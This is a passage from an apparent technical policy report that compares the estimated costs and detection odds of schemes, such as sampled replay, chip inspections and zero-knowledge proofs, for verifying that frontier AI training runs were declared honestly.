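The number of draws grows with the square of the budget. A larger budget allows the parties to replay more segments. It also lets the prover store more checkpoints, so each segment is shorter and takes less compute to replay. With a 1% budget, the prover can store only about 740 checkpoints for a month, which makes each segment 1,340 steps long. Storing them for a week instead allows nearly 3,000 checkpoints and segments of 340 steps.

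Fifteen draws are a reasonable check against gross fraud. They have a 79% chance of catching a prover that invented a tenth of its record, but only a 14% chance of catching one that invented 1%. If the prover compares the expected penalty with the expected gain, a 14% chance of detection deters it only if the penalty is more than about seven times what it hopes to gain. With four draws, the penalty has to be about 25 times the gain.

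A verifier with many runs to inspect will usually have a better chance of catching a false one if it spreads its replay budget across all of them instead of concentrating it on a few. With a week of storage, it could draw 15 segments from each of 20 runs or 300 segments from one run chosen at random. If one of the 20 runs is 1% false, spreading the draws gives a 14% chance of catching it, but concentrating them gives less than 5%, because the verifier will probably inspect the wrong run. If that run is 10% false, the chances are 79% and 5%. The provers would have to store checkpoints for all 20 runs either way.

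How much replay a 1% budget allows depends on what else it has to cover. If the prover covers storage separately and the budget is only for replay, it is enough to replay 67 segments of 150 steps, which gives a 49% chance of catching a 1% falsification. If the budget also has to cover a 5% slowdown for determinism, that slowdown alone exceeds it and leaves nothing for replay.

### Published figures for whole verification systems

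No published estimate covers replay, storage, slowdown and inspector hardware for the same frontier training run. Figures for partial checks, such as the 1.3% for Choi and colleagues' loss tests, leave out most of these items. Broader figures are often targets or cover only the hardware.

Shavit lists replay, storage and pauses as running costs but does not estimate their size. He contrasts overheads of 1% and 20%, but only as illustrations. For the example run, these would be $0.8 million and $16.7 million. The low case falls between these two figures, and the high case is above both.

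Shavit also expects the costs to grow linearly with the prover's total computation. They do if the prover trains ten runs of the same size instead of one. For a single run with ten times the computation, replay and storage at the cheapest segment length cost 5.6 times as much if the verifier still looks for a 1% falsification, and 18 times as much if it looks for the same absolute amount as in the smaller run.

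The budget above leaves out one of the pauses on Shavit's list. In his proposal, chips also save parts of the model at random moments so that inspectors can later link a chip to a declared run. His calculations assume one such snapshot per chip every ten days, or 2,000 a day for the example run's 20,000 chips. If the whole cluster waits 0.07 seconds each time a chip copies its share of the training state, the run loses 0.16% of its time, or about $135,000.

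Shavit estimates the staff needed to inspect chips. To catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year out of 10 million. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that takes 232 people, somewhat fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If each inspector cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $46 million, less than 0.03% of the annual rental revenue from 10 million chips at $2 an hour. Physical inspection therefore costs much less than replay, although this estimate excludes travel, transporting the chips and tracking who owns them.

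Cankaya's limit of 10%, and ideally 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware is a target rather than an estimate. He adds that much higher costs would be sensible if they prevented a catastrophe.

A limit set as a percentage of hardware cost is a different percentage of a run's cost. Suppose the example's data centre costs $1 billion and lasts four years, long enough for 16 such runs. Ten percent of the hardware cost is then $6.3 million per run, or 7.5% of the run's cost. The low case would slightly exceed this limit. The 1% target allows $0.6 million per run.

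That target is hard to reconcile with Cankaya's own view that verification by sampling becomes statistically useful with hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period. In his example, 90% confidence that no more than 0.1% of reports are false takes about 2,300 checks. That many checks cost little if each covers one request to a finished model, but if each covers a segment of the example run, replay and storage together cost 25% as much as the run, even at the cheapest segment length.

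Estimates for individual pieces of hardware are lower. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of optical taps on traffic inside a data centre at about 0.2% to 1.5% of the centre's total cost. A verifier must also stop hidden communication that bypasses the taps, for example by radio. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that materials for enclosures, sensors and jamming would cost less than 1% of the monitored cluster's cost.

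*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's team, describes a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the initial verification hardware for the whole agreement would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The table converts these figures to the example run, using the same $1 billion data centre.

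| Source | Kind of figure | Cost per run | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 1% and 20% | Illustration | $0.8 million and $16.7 million | No estimate behind either figure |
| Cankaya, under 10%, ideally under 1% | Target | Under $6.3 million, ideally under $0.6 million | No itemised budget |
| Cankaya, network taps | Estimate | $0.13–0.94 million | Replay, checkpoint storage, slowdown |
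| MIRI, defences against hidden communication | Estimate | Under $0.6 million | Replay, checkpoint storage, labour |
| Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A hardware | Estimate, reported second-hand | $0.06–0.6 million | Replay, checkpoint storage, slowdown |

The most expensive hardware item costs about an eighth as much per run as replay and storage do in the low case, so checking training runs could cost much more than the 1% estimated for verification hardware.

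Budgets for inference also look small. A verifier might set aside a replay server with 1% of a data centre's compute. If the server works at a tenth of the normal efficiency, it can repeat one computation in a thousand. A prover could then expect to run about 1,000 false computations before the server detects one. This may be harmless for inference, because each computation can be a single short request.

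The same allowance covers little checking of a training run. Replaying one thousand 150-step segments would repeat 15% of the example run and take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train Chinchilla about 16 times. Replaying 0.1% of the run would cover about seven segments and give a 6% chance of detecting falsification in 1% of the run.

### An estimate for zero-knowledge proofs

The most detailed published budget, by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, is for proofs rather than replay on a trusted cluster. They claim that a prover could make a frontier run verifiable for 2% to 10% of the run's cost. An earlier estimate of the overhead for zero-knowledge proofs was about 500,000 times the training itself.

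Their protocol has four stages:

1. Before training, the prover commits to its dataset, the initial weights and a precise description of one training step.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Separate devices hash the messages between servers.
3. The auditor picks a step and an operation. The prover repeats the computation on its own chips to recover the intermediate values.
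4. The prover runs a public checking program in software that also produces a zero-knowledge proof of the result. The program compares the values with the hashes and recalculates a random sample of them.

Most of the saving comes from the sampling in the last stage. The prover proves only 4,605 of the numbers in a large matrix product. If 1% of the numbers are false, the chance that all 4,605 are correct is about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling reduces the work of proving a step by a factor of about 82,000. The program also follows the chips' rounding, which earlier systems replaced with whole-number arithmetic.

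The budget is for a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, at an assumed cost of $100 million.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic software | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an optimised program; a first version took 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing recent weights (81 TB) | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
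| Proofs for the auditor | 0.33% | Estimated |

The measurement of determinism's overhead is also useful for replay because it covers complete training steps. The overhead was 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Nearly all of it came from the backward pass of attention, which takes a larger share of the work in long sequences. Using 8.2% instead of 5% would raise the high case for the example run from 25.5% to about 29%.

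The test did not include the common method of splitting each layer of a model across the chips of a server. Making the sums across those chips repeatable reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that this could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, although they expect much of the communication to overlap with computation.

The storage figure is low because it covers only the weights from the last 100 steps. In the example run, 100 steps take twelve and a half minutes, so the auditor would have to choose which steps to check almost immediately. To let the auditor choose from all of a 100,000-step run, the prover would have to keep 81 PB. At the price assumed in the estimate, that costs $50 million a year, half the training budget. The suggested alternative is to keep occasional checkpoints and regenerate the rest, but this requires the same kinds of storage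 and recomputation as sampled replay. Proving an update with Adam also requires more than the weights.

The 0.33% for proofs pays for 10,000 checks of single operations at about $12 each, about 600 checks of one or more layers, and ten proofs of full steps at $14,000 each. The smaller checks would probably expose steps that the prover never trained, but they could easily miss a local change. Ten full-step proofs have a 10% chance of catching a prover that falsified 1% of its steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of 500 to 1,000 random full-step proofs at $7 million to $14 million. Each full-step proof costs about 14 times as much as running the step again.

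Even $14,000 may be far too little for a full step. Each number in the gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, and the cost estimate is for 2,048 tokens, while a step of the example run has 50 million. Proving sums that long for a model like Llama would take about 700 times as much work as the whole estimate covers, or roughly $10 million per step. The prover could avoid this by committing to the gradient from each small group of tokens and letting the auditor sample among them, but the budget doesn't include those commitments.

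The central part of the design, proving a backward pass with the chips' own rounding, has also not yet been demonstrated, even for a language model with only a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say that failing to solve it would force them to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, so it could not check the example run.

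A verifier could spend much less by checking only how much computation a run used. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs for this would cost $15,000 to $25,000. A larger model than the declared one would not match the committed weights, and extra training steps would show up as extra network messages. If the prover trained on 10% more data than it committed to, 49 random checks of the training batches would find data from outside the committed set with 99% probability. These checks still need the network devices and the hashes from the original run, but they avoid most of the expense of replay because the verifier doesn't check whether every part of the training happened as declared.
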